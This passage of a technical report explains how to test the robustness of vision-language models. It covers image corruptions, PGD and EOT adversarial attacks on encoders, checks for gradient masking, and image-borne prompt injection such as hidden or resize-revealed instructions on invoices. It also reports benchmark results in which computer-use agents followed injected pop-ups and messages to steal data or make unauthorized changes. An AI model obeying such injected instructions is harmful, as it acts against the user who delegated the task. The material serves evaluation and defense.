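Testers usually use software to degrade copies of clean images. Severity levels set how strong a corruption is, such as rotation by 5, 15 or 30 degrees. Suppose a model answers 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly on clean images and 81% on blurred ones. The absolute drop is 9 percentage points, and the relative drop is 9/90, or 10%.

That relative drop can make a model that guesses well look more robust than it is. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, therefore also run each model without the image. If the model above still gets 40% right, the image adds 50 points to its accuracy, and blur removes 9 of those points, or 18%. They call this ratio the relative corruption error.

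Worst-corruption accuracy is a model's accuracy under the single corruption setting that lowers it most. It differs from robust accuracy, which takes the worst permitted version of each image. If a model misreads 10 of 100 invoices when they are blurred and 10 others when they are rotated, its worst-corruption accuracy is 90%. Its robust accuracy over those two corruptions is 80%, because it reads only 80 invoices correctly in both versions.

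### What 133 corruptions did to open models

Saxena and colleagues used 49 types of alteration. They applied 42 at low, middle and high severity and the other seven, such as flipping the picture, at a single setting, for a total of 133 settings. They tested 11 models from four open families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3). The main results cover nine models that answer without reasoning at length first.

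The questions came from two benchmarks, MMBench and MMMU-Pro, and only MMBench tests vision well. Removing the image lowered the models' scores by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level exam questions. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored higher with corrupted images than with clean ones in 74% of settings. The table shows average drops on MMBench, in percentage points.

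| Corruption | Qwen3-VL: low | Middle | High | InternVL3.5: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

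Glass blur, which scrambles neighboring pixels as frosted glass does, lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average at its mildest setting. Darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowered them by 1.6 points. Across all corruptions, the rank correlation between severity and the drop in score was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, where 1 would mean that the drop always grows with severity.

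Some of this mismatch arises because the team set each severity scale independently, so "low" glass blur isn't necessarily comparable to "low" compression. The reversal within glass blur may occur because the only setting listed as rising with severity is the amount of smoothing, which could soften the scrambled edges. The team also counted every reversal, however small, and with at most 869 questions per benchmark, a few answers can reverse the order of two nearly equal drops. Still, a tester who judges by eye which corruptions matter will probably choose badly.

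The largest losses came from upsampling (up to 33.9 points, on Molmo2-8B) and elastic distortion, which warps the image (up to 28.8, on InternVL3.5-8B). Saxena and colleagues suspect that both disturb the small patches into which the encoder divides an image. This is plausible for elastic distortion, but the upsampling result is harder to explain because enlarging an image discards nothing. Shrinking an image to 15% of its size discards most of the pixels, yet each family lost only 5 to 10 points on average. The published settings give only a scale factor for upsampling, so the software may also have cropped the enlarged image. If it did, the models lost part of the scene, and the drop is weak evidence about the effect of resampling.

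Another headline result needs a similar check. Flipping images upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and inverting their colors lowered them by 10.1, but the team kept the original questions and answers. A red car is cyan in an inverted image, and a cup above a plate is below it after a vertical flip, so some of the "errors" may be correct descriptions of the altered image. Before counting a failure, a tester has to confirm that the corruption left the right answer unchanged.

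Mean corruption error, a measure from older image-classification benchmarks, can exaggerate a model's advantage in robustness because it mostly reflects accuracy on clean images. It divides a model's error rate under each corruption by a reference model's and averages the ratios. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 62.9% against Gemma-3-12B, almost the same as the ratio of their error rates on clean images (9.3% to 14.7%, or 63%). A report should therefore always give the clean accuracy and the drop under corruption as well.

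### Photos with real flaws

Real photos often have several flaws at once, while software that simulates corruption applies one at a time. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 1,859 photos that blind and low-vision people had taken of household products. They kept only photos that most crowdworkers could describe, then checked by hand whether each model named the product, brand and variety correctly.

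GPT-4.1, the best of the four models but since superseded, identified 98.5% of products in clear photos and 74.9% in flawed ones. Molmo 72B fell from 86.8% to 36.1%. Of the 1,130 flawed photos, 59% had more than one problem, and GPT-4.1 scored 69.4% on those. Combined flaws can reduce accuracy more than their separate effects would predict. GPT-4.1 got 78% right with blur alone and 89% with rotation alone, so if the two acted independently, it would get about 71% right with both. It got 57%, although on only 75 photos.

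These results also show how much the weights matter. GPT-4.1's expected accuracy is about 94% if a fifth of a user's photos are flawed, but about 84% if three fifths are. Garg and colleagues selected their photos by quality, so the firm can't take the weights from the proportions in their dataset and would have to sample its own photos.

Real flawed photos have no clean copy of the same scene for comparison, unlike photos corrupted by software. They may also show harder products, such as cans with curved labels, so the flaw may not be the only cause of errors. A sound test therefore uses synthetic corruption to isolate a cause and real photos to estimate the total loss in accuracy. The firm can reuse the same harmless photos to check how often a guard model blocks them by mistake.

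### Errors without any corruption

Models also fail on clear images, and not always in the same way, so the clean score may not be the stable baseline that a corruption test assumes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 easy questions, arranged in families of four close variants; 316 of the questions include an image. Each original question was one that at least one leading model had failed and at least three of four people had solved.

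They collected six answers per question from each of 18 models and estimated both single-try accuracy and the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in total. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. If its errors had been spread randomly across questions and attempts, it would have had about a 70% chance (0.978¹⁶) of giving 16 correct answers in a row. It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

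A model's inconsistent answers can look like damage from corruption. Suppose a model reads a particular invoice correctly nine times in ten. If a tester runs the same clean photo twice, the model will be right the first time and wrong the second in 9% of pairs. If the second photo were blurred but the blur had no effect, a tester counting cases of "right when clean, wrong when blurred" would wrongly attribute these errors to the blur. Running the clean images at least twice shows how large this effect is. Saxena and colleagues avoided it in their main comparison by switching off randomness, which deployed systems often leave on.

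Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, chiefly misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). An AI judge assigned these labels, and a second AI judge put the perception share at 72%. The figure partly reflects the test, since 58% of the questions include an image and the authors chose them to be hard for models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), using different tasks and categories, attributed 53% of 8,573 failures to perception.

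Extra reasoning rarely fixes such errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency rose by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on visual ones. Similarly, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-4B lost more points under its worst corruption (29.5) than the direct version did (26.3).

### A control for attacks: random noise of equal size

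When an attack lowers accuracy, a tester needs to know whether any change of that size would have lowered it as much. The control is random noise with the same norm as the attack's perturbation, added to the same images at the same point in the pipeline.

Suppose two models each read 94% of clean invoices correctly and 40% of attacked ones. With random noise instead of an attack, model A reads 92% correctly and model B reads 46%.

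- The gap between clean and noise is 2 points for A and 48 for B. It measures fragility to any disturbance of that size.
- The gap between noise and attack is 52 points for A and 6 for B. It measures what the attacker gains by searching.

Model A has a security problem, but Model B has a quality problem that would appear without an attacker. Calling Model B's 54-point loss "adversarial" would mislead whoever has to fix it. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) reports such a model, a robot-control model that failed on 48% of tasks on average under Gaussian noise and on 85% under salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to black or white. The noise did not match the size of any attack, but the result shows why a high failure rate alone is weak evidence that an attack is clever.

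Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, ran the control on photographs from GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday scenes. Their attack used ten gradient steps within ε = 4/255. The table gives accuracy on questions about how objects relate, such as whether a biscuit is to the left of a banana. The last three models are versions of LLaVA-1.5 with encoders trained on attacked images to make them more robust.

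| Model | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.3% | 57.3% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 53.3% | 53.0% | 37.7% |
| SLADE | 57.4% | 57.4% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 50.2% | 50.2% | 47.8% |
| TeCoA | 46.5% | 46.5% | 45.0% |

Noise barely lowered LLaVA-1.5's score, while the attack lowered it by 21 points, so nearly all of the loss came from the attack's search for a harmful perturbation. However, the noise and the attack were not perfectly matched in size. The noise had a standard deviation of ε/2 and was cut off at ε, so it respected the same L∞ bound, but its L2 norm was only about 48% of the maximum that bound allows. Gradient attacks usually come closer to that maximum. A stricter control would shuffle the attack's own changes among the pixels, which preserves the norms almost exactly. This would probably not close the 21-point gap, given that the weaker noise had no visible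 effect.

The number of tries should match too. If the attacker may test 100 altered images and keep the most harmful one, the tester should draw 100 noise patterns per image and report the worst result as well as the average.

### Why neither test predicts the other

The earlier model of the score as a weighted sum of pixel values shows why a network can withstand random noise and still fail under attack. An attacker chooses all n changes to push the score in the same direction. If the directions are random instead, most of the changes cancel. With equal weights, the typical shift in the score is then smaller by a factor of √n, or about 582 for a 336 × 336 color image, even though the norm of the perturbation is the same. The table shows the same pattern in real networks.

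It also shows that the two tests can rank models in opposite orders. LLaVA-1.5 leads TeCoA by 11 points under random noise and trails it by 9 under attack. Malik and colleagues found a similar reversal. LLaVA averaged 54.6% on clean visual questions with its standard encoder and 48.5% with the hardened FARE encoder. Added noise barely affected the standard version's performance on clean images. Under their strongest attack, at ε = 8/255, the standard version scored zero and the FARE version scored 14.2%.

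Surviving attacks does not guarantee good results on difficult natural images. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested image encoders on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that an older kind of classifier consistently got wrong. People label these photographs correctly about 90% of the time. Encoders hardened against attacks averaged 34% accuracy, lower than standard CLIP encoders. The size of the gap may differ in VLMs, because the averages cover different numbers of models and the study tested the encoders as classifiers, not as parts of a VLM.

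Adversarial training at ε = 4/255 covers only images in which no color value changes by more than four steps on the 0–255 scale. Rotating an invoice by five degrees shifts its printed edges, so a white pixel can become black, a change of up to 255 steps. Training within the small bound gives no assurance about images that far outside it.

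## Optimised adversarial images

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for a harmful perturbation with white-box access, and most published robustness scores for VLMs come from PGD or a close variant.

### The search, step by step

The search needs a number to push up. For a VLM this is usually the sequence loss, the same quantity that developers minimize in training:

L(x) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, p)

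Here x is the image, p is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct answer. Suppose the answer is 1480, the model writes one token per digit, and it gives the correct digits probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.99. The loss is then 0.09. If an altered image cuts the probability of the 8 to 0.02, the loss rises to 3.95 and the model will almost always write a different digit.

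With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, PGD works like this:

1. **Start.** Copy the original image x₀ and add a little random noise within the bound ε.
2. **Differentiate.** Run the image, the question and the correct answer through the model, then compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. **Step.** Move each value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss: x ← x + α·sign(gradient).
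4. **Project.** Return any value that has moved more than ε from its original to the edge of the allowed range, x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε. Mathematicians call this range the ε-ball.
5. **Clip.** Return any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest valid value.
6. **Repeat** steps 2 to 5 for the chosen number of iterations.

Step 3 uses only the sign because an L∞ bound limits each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less does not allow a larger change to another.

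If ε is 8/255 and α is 2/255, a grey pixel of value 120 whose gradient stays positive reaches 128 after four iterations and stays there. A white pixel is already at 255, so it can only get darker. Because an invoice is mostly blank paper, clipping leaves an attacker with about half the pixel changes that would be available on a photograph.

Small departures from this recipe can change a result. Zini and colleagues name a signed-gradient method, but their pseudocode steps along the raw gradient, and its loop projects into the ε-ball without clipping to valid pixel values. If their code does the same, the length of each step depends on the size of each encoder's gradients, and at ε = 0.2 some images could contain pixel values outside the valid range.

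### Wrong answers and chosen answers

The procedure above is untargeted, since any wrong answer raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the text they want, such as €7,480, and moves each pixel to lower the loss. This usually takes longer, and Malik and colleagues gave their untargeted attacks 100 iterations per run and their targeted ones 10,000. In the targeted attacks, they tried to make LLaVA caption 25 photographs with each of three unrelated texts, including a request to reset a password. With its standard CLIP encoder, LLaVA produced the attacker's text almost every time. With the hardened FARE encoder, some attacks failed at ε = 4/255, but most succeeded at 8/255.

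Plain PGD leaves the tester to choose the step size α. If it is too large, the search keeps jumping over the harmful images, and if it is too small, the iterations run out before the search reaches one. Auto-PGD, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at intervals. When the loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best image found so far. It also carries part of each move into the next, which smooths the path. This removes one common cause of accidentally weak attacks, but it doesn't correct for a poorly chosen loss.

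### One question, many right answers

Choosing the loss is harder for a VLM than for a classifier because a VLM can write the same answer in different ways. An attack can raise the loss by making "€1,480" very unlikely, but the model may still answer correctly with "1480 euros".

Benchmarks collect several references because an image or question can have more than one acceptable answer. COCO, a set of everyday photographs, has five human captions per image, and the usual question-answering sets have ten human answers per question. CIDEr, the usual caption score, rewards word sequences shared with the references, gives rarer ones more weight, and can exceed 100. An attack optimised against a single reference may just push the model from one acceptable answer to another.

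In *AdPO*, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026) attack the reference captions one at a time. They run 100 iterations of Auto-PGD against the first caption, score the model's output, and move on to the next caption only if the score is still at least 10 on COCO or 2 on Flickr30k. For questions, they go through the five most common answers and stop when the score reaches zero. Stopping early saves a lot of computation, but the final score may not be the lowest the attack could reach. For example, an attack that brings a COCO score down to 3 stops there because the score is already below 10.

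### The same models under a weak and a strong attack

Malik and colleagues measured how much the attack procedure matters. They fitted LLaVA-1.5-7B with different vision encoders and attacked each version on 500 randomly chosen images from each of six datasets, two for captioning and four for question answering.

The weaker attack is one 100-iteration run of Auto-PGD against a single reference, at half precision. Half precision stores each number in 16 bits, so the smallest gradients round to zero, which gives the attack no direction for changing those pixels. The stronger attack is a multi-stage ensemble that uses several references. It sets aside the images on which the model has already failed and attacks the rest again at single precision (32 bits).

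The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four question-answering sets, with ε = 8/255 for both attacks. The last column gives clean accuracy on TextVQA alone, where the model has to read text in the picture.

| Vision encoder | Clean | One run | Ensemble | TextVQA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (standard) | 54.6 | 12.5 | 0 | 42.9 |
| FARE | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 | 31.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 46.4 | 21.8 | 13.1 | 24.9 |
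| ViT-B/16, hardened on ImageNet only | 36.6 | 19.1 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| AdvXL-H | 44.6 | 25.8 | 21.3 | 21.0 |
| AdvXL-G | 45.8 | 27.6 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 | 39.0 |

FARE and AdvXL-H appear equally robust in the single run, but AdvXL-H leads by seven points under the ensemble. The ensemble removed 45% of the accuracy that FARE had kept in the single run and only 17% of AdvXL-H's, so a reader can't correct the result of a weak test by subtracting a fixed amount. The gap between the two attacks is larger for captions. With FARE, the average CIDEr score fell from 87.6 to 39.0 under the single run and to 13.0 under the ensemble.

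The ensemble differs from the single run in references, precision and total number of iterations, and the experiment doesn't measure the effect of each difference separately. A tester who can make only one of these changes therefore can't tell from these results which to choose.

Changing the prompt was an even weaker defense. Earlier research, which used the single run, had reported that a VLM resists attacks better if the prompt warns that the image may be altered, or begins with a random string or sentence. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test on captions with the ensemble, these prompts helped the standard LLaVA only marginally, though they added some robustness to models whose encoders were already robust.

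### What a robust encoder costs

FARE fine-tunes CLIP on attacked images. For each training image, an inner search looks for a perturbation that pushes the encoder's output away from the original CLIP's output for the clean image. The outer step then adjusts the weights to bring the output back. Because the fine-tuned encoder stays close to CLIP, it can replace CLIP in an existing VLM without retraining the rest. Malik and colleagues argue that this compatibility also limits how robust the encoder can become.

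The loss of accuracy on clean images depends heavily on the task. In one set of tests, replacing CLIP with FARE made no difference on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photos. Accuracy fell by 8 points on the general questions of VQAv2 and by 12 on TextVQA. For a firm that wants a model to read invoices, the TextVQA figure, a relative loss of 28%, is more relevant than the average.

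Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*. They transplanted layers from FARE into standard CLIP one at a time and tested the hybrid as an image classifier at ε = 4/255. The first layer alone raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55%, and adding the first attention module raised it to 80.7%. FARE's first layer is a low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and suppresses the fine detail through which perturbations have much of their effect. The attention module after it responds almost identically to every image. Its output for a random photograph had an average similarity of 0.95 to its output for a blank white image, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP. Small print is mostly fine detail, so the filter probably removes some of the digits along with the perturbations.

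Two approaches reduce this loss of accuracy on clean images. One is to train the encoder on attacked images from the start, using a very large set of captioned web images, instead of fine-tuning it on ImageNet afterwards. The two AdvXLCLIP encoders were trained this way. The larger one, AdvXLCLIP-H, scores 42.3% on clean TextVQA, within a point of standard CLIP. It still falls to 17.8% under the ensemble attack, so calling it robust doesn't mean that the model answers most questions correctly when attacked.

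Liu and colleagues' AdPO changes the training objective. The model describes a clean and an attacked version of each image. Training makes the first description more likely for the clean image and the second less likely for the attacked one. A further term rewards the correct description of the attacked image. Liu and colleagues train the encoder with a small language model of 450 million parameters, then move it into LLaVA. On clean TextVQA, they report 35.5%, compared with 37.1% for CLIP and 31.9% for FARE. Under attack at ε = 4/255, they report 17.6%, compared with 9.1% for FARE.

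Malik and colleagues tested AdPO with their ensemble and agree that it beats FARE, but they found both "similarly limited" under strong attack. The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues trained their encoders, including FARE, at a budget of 2/255, while Malik and colleagues used 4/255. On VQAv2 at 8/255, FARE scores 10.1% in Liu's paper and 19.1% in Malik's. A buyer comparing two defenses needs results for both from the same test.

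The encoder also seems to need hardening before the layers that follow it. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA's projector and language model on attacked images but left the standard CLIP encoder unchanged. Clean accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the ensemble stayed at zero. This is probably because the encoder's output for an attacked image contains too little of the original picture for later layers to recover, so the training only disturbs what they had learned. With the hardened encoder AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised accuracy under the ensemble from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. The gain under the single run was only 1.5 points, so a weak attack can hide the benefit of a good defense as well as make a bad one look effective.

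### When the search is what fails

If an attack fails, either no harmful image exists within the bound or the search missed one that does. With gradient masking, harmful images exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. JPEG compression, for example, includes a rounding step whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. An extremely confident model also produces tiny gradients, and a defense that randomly transforms the image changes the gradient on every call.

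The symptoms can appear even without a defense. Malik and colleagues also tested versions of LLaVA in which they had fine-tuned the whole language model. These are the average question-answering scores with the standard, undefended CLIP encoder:

| ε | One run | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 4/255 | 18.5% | 0.2% |
| 8/255 | 17.1% | 0% |

Under the single run, quadrupling the budget lowered the model's accuracy by only 2.4 points. When accuracy barely falls as the budget grows and stays well above zero, the search has probably got stuck, and the ensemble's results confirm that this happened here. The single-run column alone could wrongly suggest that a sixth of the questions are immune to attack.

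Carlini and colleagues' checklist contains the main tests for this problem, and each has a particular form for VLMs.

- **More iterations.** The tester plots accuracy against the number of iterations and continues until the line is flat. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, note that leading attacks on VLMs begin to level off at around 300 iterations and still improve after 1,000. Those attacks work through several stand-in encoders, which may slow them down, but the figures give reason to doubt that 100 iterations are always enough.
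- **Restarts.** The tester runs the search from several random starting points and keeps the worst result for each image. If every run has a 60% chance of finding a harmful version that exists, one run misses 40% of them and five independent runs miss about 1%. A good starting point can also stand in for many iterations. Shahgir and colleagues trained a network to propose one, and an attack that used it succeeded 63.4% of the time after 50 iterations, compared with 61.6% after 300 from a random start.
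- **Larger budgets.** When answers are open-ended, accuracy should fall to zero, not just to chance level, as ε grows. For a targeted attack that imitates another picture, ε = 1 lets the attacker replace the image completely, so the success rate should approach 100%.
- **Attacks without gradients.** Neither random search nor an image built on another model should do more damage than the white-box attack. LLaVA with FARE passes this check in Malik and colleagues' data. At 8/255, images built on FARE itself cut its COCO score to 19, while images built on three other encoders left it at 96 or more.

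One of Zini and colleagues' results needs the third check. They call Phi-3.5-Vision "highly robust" because their targeted attack succeeded only 2.0% of the time at ε = 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.2. But their untargeted attack broke the same model at least 93% of the time, so its encoder's output is easy to shift. Quadrupling the budget didn't help the targeted attack, which suggests a weak search at least as much as a strong model. Rerunning that attack at ε = 1, where the attacker could submit the target picture itself, would largely settle the question. If it still failed, the 2% would reflect the attack's limits and would not be evidence of Phi-3.5's robustness.

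### Defenses that use randomness

A defense that randomly changes the image should be tested with an attack designed for it. Suppose the software adds fresh noise to every invoice before the model reads it. A gradient computed with one noise sample is correct for that sample but may point the wrong way for the next, so ordinary PGD does not move steadily toward an adversarial image.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single gradient with an average over K random samples n₁ to n_K:

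g = (1/K) Σₖ ∇L(x + nₖ)

Averaging the gradient over K noise samples reduces the random error by a factor of √K and keeps the part common to all the samples. With K = 25, the random error falls to a fifth, but the attack takes 25 times the computation. The same method applies to random crops, rotations or rewordings of the question. *PDA* (2026), a defense that paraphrases and splits up the question at random, acknowledges that an attack computed through one random version "may be mismatched to the defense", and also tests attacks that target the random parts.

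Malik and colleagues tested the noise defense on LLaVA with standard CLIP, where accuracy under attack is otherwise close to zero. They built expectation over transformation (EOT) into the ensemble attack and sampled its noise from a range that included the defender's. Even so, adding noise raised scores under attack to about the level of models with robust encoders and barely lowered clean performance.

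They also investigated why noise helps. It changes the encoder's output much more for an attacked image than for a clean one, and moves the attacked image's output back toward that of its clean counterpart. As the noise increased, the similarity between these two outputs rose from 0.53 to 0.71. For their most robust model, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise, so there was little to correct.

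The defense needs few resources and appears to have survived an adaptive attack, but Malik and colleagues write that the gains do not extend to "fully white-box adaptive adversaries" and recommend noise only where the attacker doesn't know about it. Their caution is justified because EOT addresses only the randomness of the gradient. An attacker who knew the whole defense could also average over more samples, run the attack for longer, and choose a loss that favors perturbations that survive noise. Until someone has tried these changes, the published score is an upper limit on robust accuracy.

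Randomness also changes what counts as a success. An altered invoice might fool the model with only 30% of noise samples. A single test reveals little about that rate, so the tester should run each finished image many times with fresh noise and report the average success rate. A supplier who sends such an invoice every month has about a 99% chance of at least one success in a year (1 − 0.7¹²).

Many evaluations of similar defenses never reach this stage. An active line of research tries to protect CLIP, used as an image classifier, by correcting each input when it arrives. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers craft adversarial images against undefended CLIP and then run them on the defended version. The paper calls this the standard white-box setting and argues that it is realistic because attackers can download the public model but may not know what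 protects it. The attack is non-adaptive, so a high score shows only that perturbations made for the undefended model fail on the defended one.

Some of these defenses weaken even without an adaptive attacker. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing training-free methods degrade sharply as attacks get stronger. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports limited robustness for one of them, test-time counterattack, under 100 iterations of PGD. *ATAC* (2025) provides a better example of evaluation. Its defense benefited from a flaw in untargeted gradient attacks, so the team retested it with the flaw removed and then against adaptive attacks. The paper claims only "nontrivial robustness", but this is more meaningful than a high score against an attacker who knew nothing about the defense.

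### Evidence from newer models

Most of the figures above come from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. Its encoder is easy to swap, and a 100-iteration attack on it takes a manageable amount of compute. Current models read text far better, which raises the question of whether they also resist attacks better.

Liu and colleagues applied FARE and AdPO to two later open models. The table gives TextVQA accuracy.

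| Model | Original, clean | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked | AdPO, clean | AdPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 79.3% | 65.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% | 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 78.2% | 62.4% | 22.4% | 79.0% | 36.4% |

Both models are about twice as accurate as LLaVA before any attack, and neither uses CLIP as its encoder. FARE still lowers their accuracy on clean images by 14 to 16 points, and even with AdPO, accuracy under attack is less than half of clean accuracy. Their robustness has not improved in proportion to their reading ability. These scores are also reported without the checks for gradient masking, so the true accuracy under attack may be lower.

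Outsiders can't run the white-box test on the strongest models. Shahgir and colleagues attacked open models as recent as Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, as well as the closed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but they built every perturbation using other encoders. A firm that reads its invoices with a closed model can test how well the model withstands such transferred attacks, but only the developer has the gradients needed to measure how much worse a direct attack would be.

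## Instructions hidden in images

A dishonest supplier can attack a closed model by printing an instruction on an invoice. This is image-borne prompt injection, and it doesn't require gradients. The user is innocent and may never look closely at the page. The attack does harm when it leads to an action or answer the user did not want, such as a payment to another account or a false summary.

The firm can't have the model ignore all text in images, because the model has to read the invoice to do its job, and the invoice's genuine payment terms are instructions too.

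### Four ways to carry an instruction

| Carrier | What a person sees | What should limit the attacker in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text in a scene or web page | The instruction, if they look | Area, placement and control of the surrounding page |
| Faint or tiny text | Nothing unusual at a glance | Legibility to people, area and placement |
| Text that appears only after resizing | An ordinary picture, perhaps slightly speckled | Legibility before and after resizing, and control of the file |
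| Optimized pixels that act like an instruction | An ordinary picture | A norm bound, with query and compute budgets |

For the first three carriers, a norm doesn't measure whether the instruction is legible. Suppose an attacker prints a black sentence on a white page. Shuffling the pixels inside the sentence's box leaves the L∞, L2 and L0 norms of the change unchanged, but makes the sentence unreadable to both people and models.

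A tester can measure legibility directly by recording the letters' height and contrast, how often people notice the text in normal use, and how often the model can transcribe it. The test needs both rates because the attacker wants the model to read the text and people to miss it, although the attacker doesn't have to hide the text if nobody checks the page.

Attackers differ in how much space they get on a page, where that space is, and how much control they have over the rest of the page. An advertiser rents one box on a page that somebody else wrote. A supplier sending an invoice lays out the whole document, so he can make a false instruction look like ordinary payment terms. A test that lets the attacker design the whole page fairly represents what the supplier could do but exaggerates what the advertiser could do.

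Text can appear after resizing because some methods calculate each new pixel from only a few of the old ones. When a photo shrinks from 4,032 pixels wide to 336, the simplest method keeps one pixel in 144. An attacker who alters only those pixels can determine the image the model receives while changing little of what a person sees in the original. Methods that average all 144 pixels largely prevent this. The tester should save the image as the model receives it and compare its legible text with the original's.

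A norm still suits attacks that optimize pixels, because these attackers want the picture to look unchanged. Malik and colleagues' targeted attacks made LLaVA write a request to reset a password, which shows that an attacker can control a model's output by optimizing pixels. But an attacker rarely knows what the user will ask, so the tester should build the image using one set of questions and score it on another.

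### What to count

An injection can fail at several points, so one success rate is not enough. Four measurements cover the sequence:

- **Instruction perceived.** The model can transcribe the injected text. The tester checks this in a separate run, since asking about the text would change how the model behaves in the attack.
- **Instruction attempted.** The system takes a step toward the attacker's goal, such as opening a payment form for the wrong account.
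- **Harmful action completed.** The attacker gets what he wanted. A rule can often check this from the final state of the system, here the account number in the drafted payment.
- **User's task still completed.** The system also does what the user asked. If it does both, the user may notice nothing wrong.

Suppose three agents (models that can take actions through other software) each process 100 injected invoices.

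| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction perceived | 98 | 12 | 97 |
| Instruction attempted | 6 | 6 | 40 |
| Harmful action completed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| User's task still completed | 93 | 91 | 58 |

All three have an attack success rate of 5%, but only A resists the attack. B can't read most of the injected text but follows half of what it can read, so a sharper camera would make it more dangerous. C often attempts the injected task but can't complete it, and a more capable version might succeed.

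### Agents that operate a computer

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. Each of the 306 cases combines a harmless user request with a page that displays an attacker's instruction, in a pop-up on the first three sites and in a message on the other two. In 55% of cases, the attacker wants both to steal private data and to make an unauthorized change, such as deleting a file. The text is easy for people to see because the test assumes the user has delegated the task and isn't watching.

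Three language models read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted and completed the harmful task. Their majority verdict matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions. The table gives the percentage of cases attempted and then completed, averaged over three runs. A computer-use agent controls the whole machine, including its files, while a browser-use agent works only with web pages.

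| Site | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5.6 / 4.4 | 47.8 / 31.7 | 100 / 100 |
| Booking.com | 17.8 / 12.2 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 100 / 98.3 |
| BBC News | 1.1 / 0 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 100 / 96.5 |
| Messenger | 53.9 / 51.3 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 23.3 / 16.7 |
| Email | 46.2 / 44.9 | 38.5 / 37.2 | 41.7 / 36.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored nearly all the pop-ups on Amazon but followed about half the chat messages, so its average over the five sites wouldn't match either result. In the same study, UI-TARS, a model trained to operate screens, was a real counterpart of Agent C. It was susceptible to the injections but not capable enough to carry out the harmful tasks.

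Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates for computer-use agents partly to Anthropic's built-in defenses. That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it because the two kinds of agent faced different cases. The browser agents could also read the injected text in the page's HTML, so their rates don't measure the effect of images alone. On Messenger, the computer-use agents had the higher rates, although that site accounts for only 23 of the 306 cases. A better test would give the same agent the same cases, once with screenshots alone and once with the HTML added.

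The user's request matters as much as the attacker's text. On the email site, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the harmful task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails and in 17% when the user asked for a summary. Sending a message is a natural part of replying to emails. A firm that tests its invoice reader only by asking for the total may therefore underestimate the risk when a user asks it to pay the invoice.

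### Faint and tiny text

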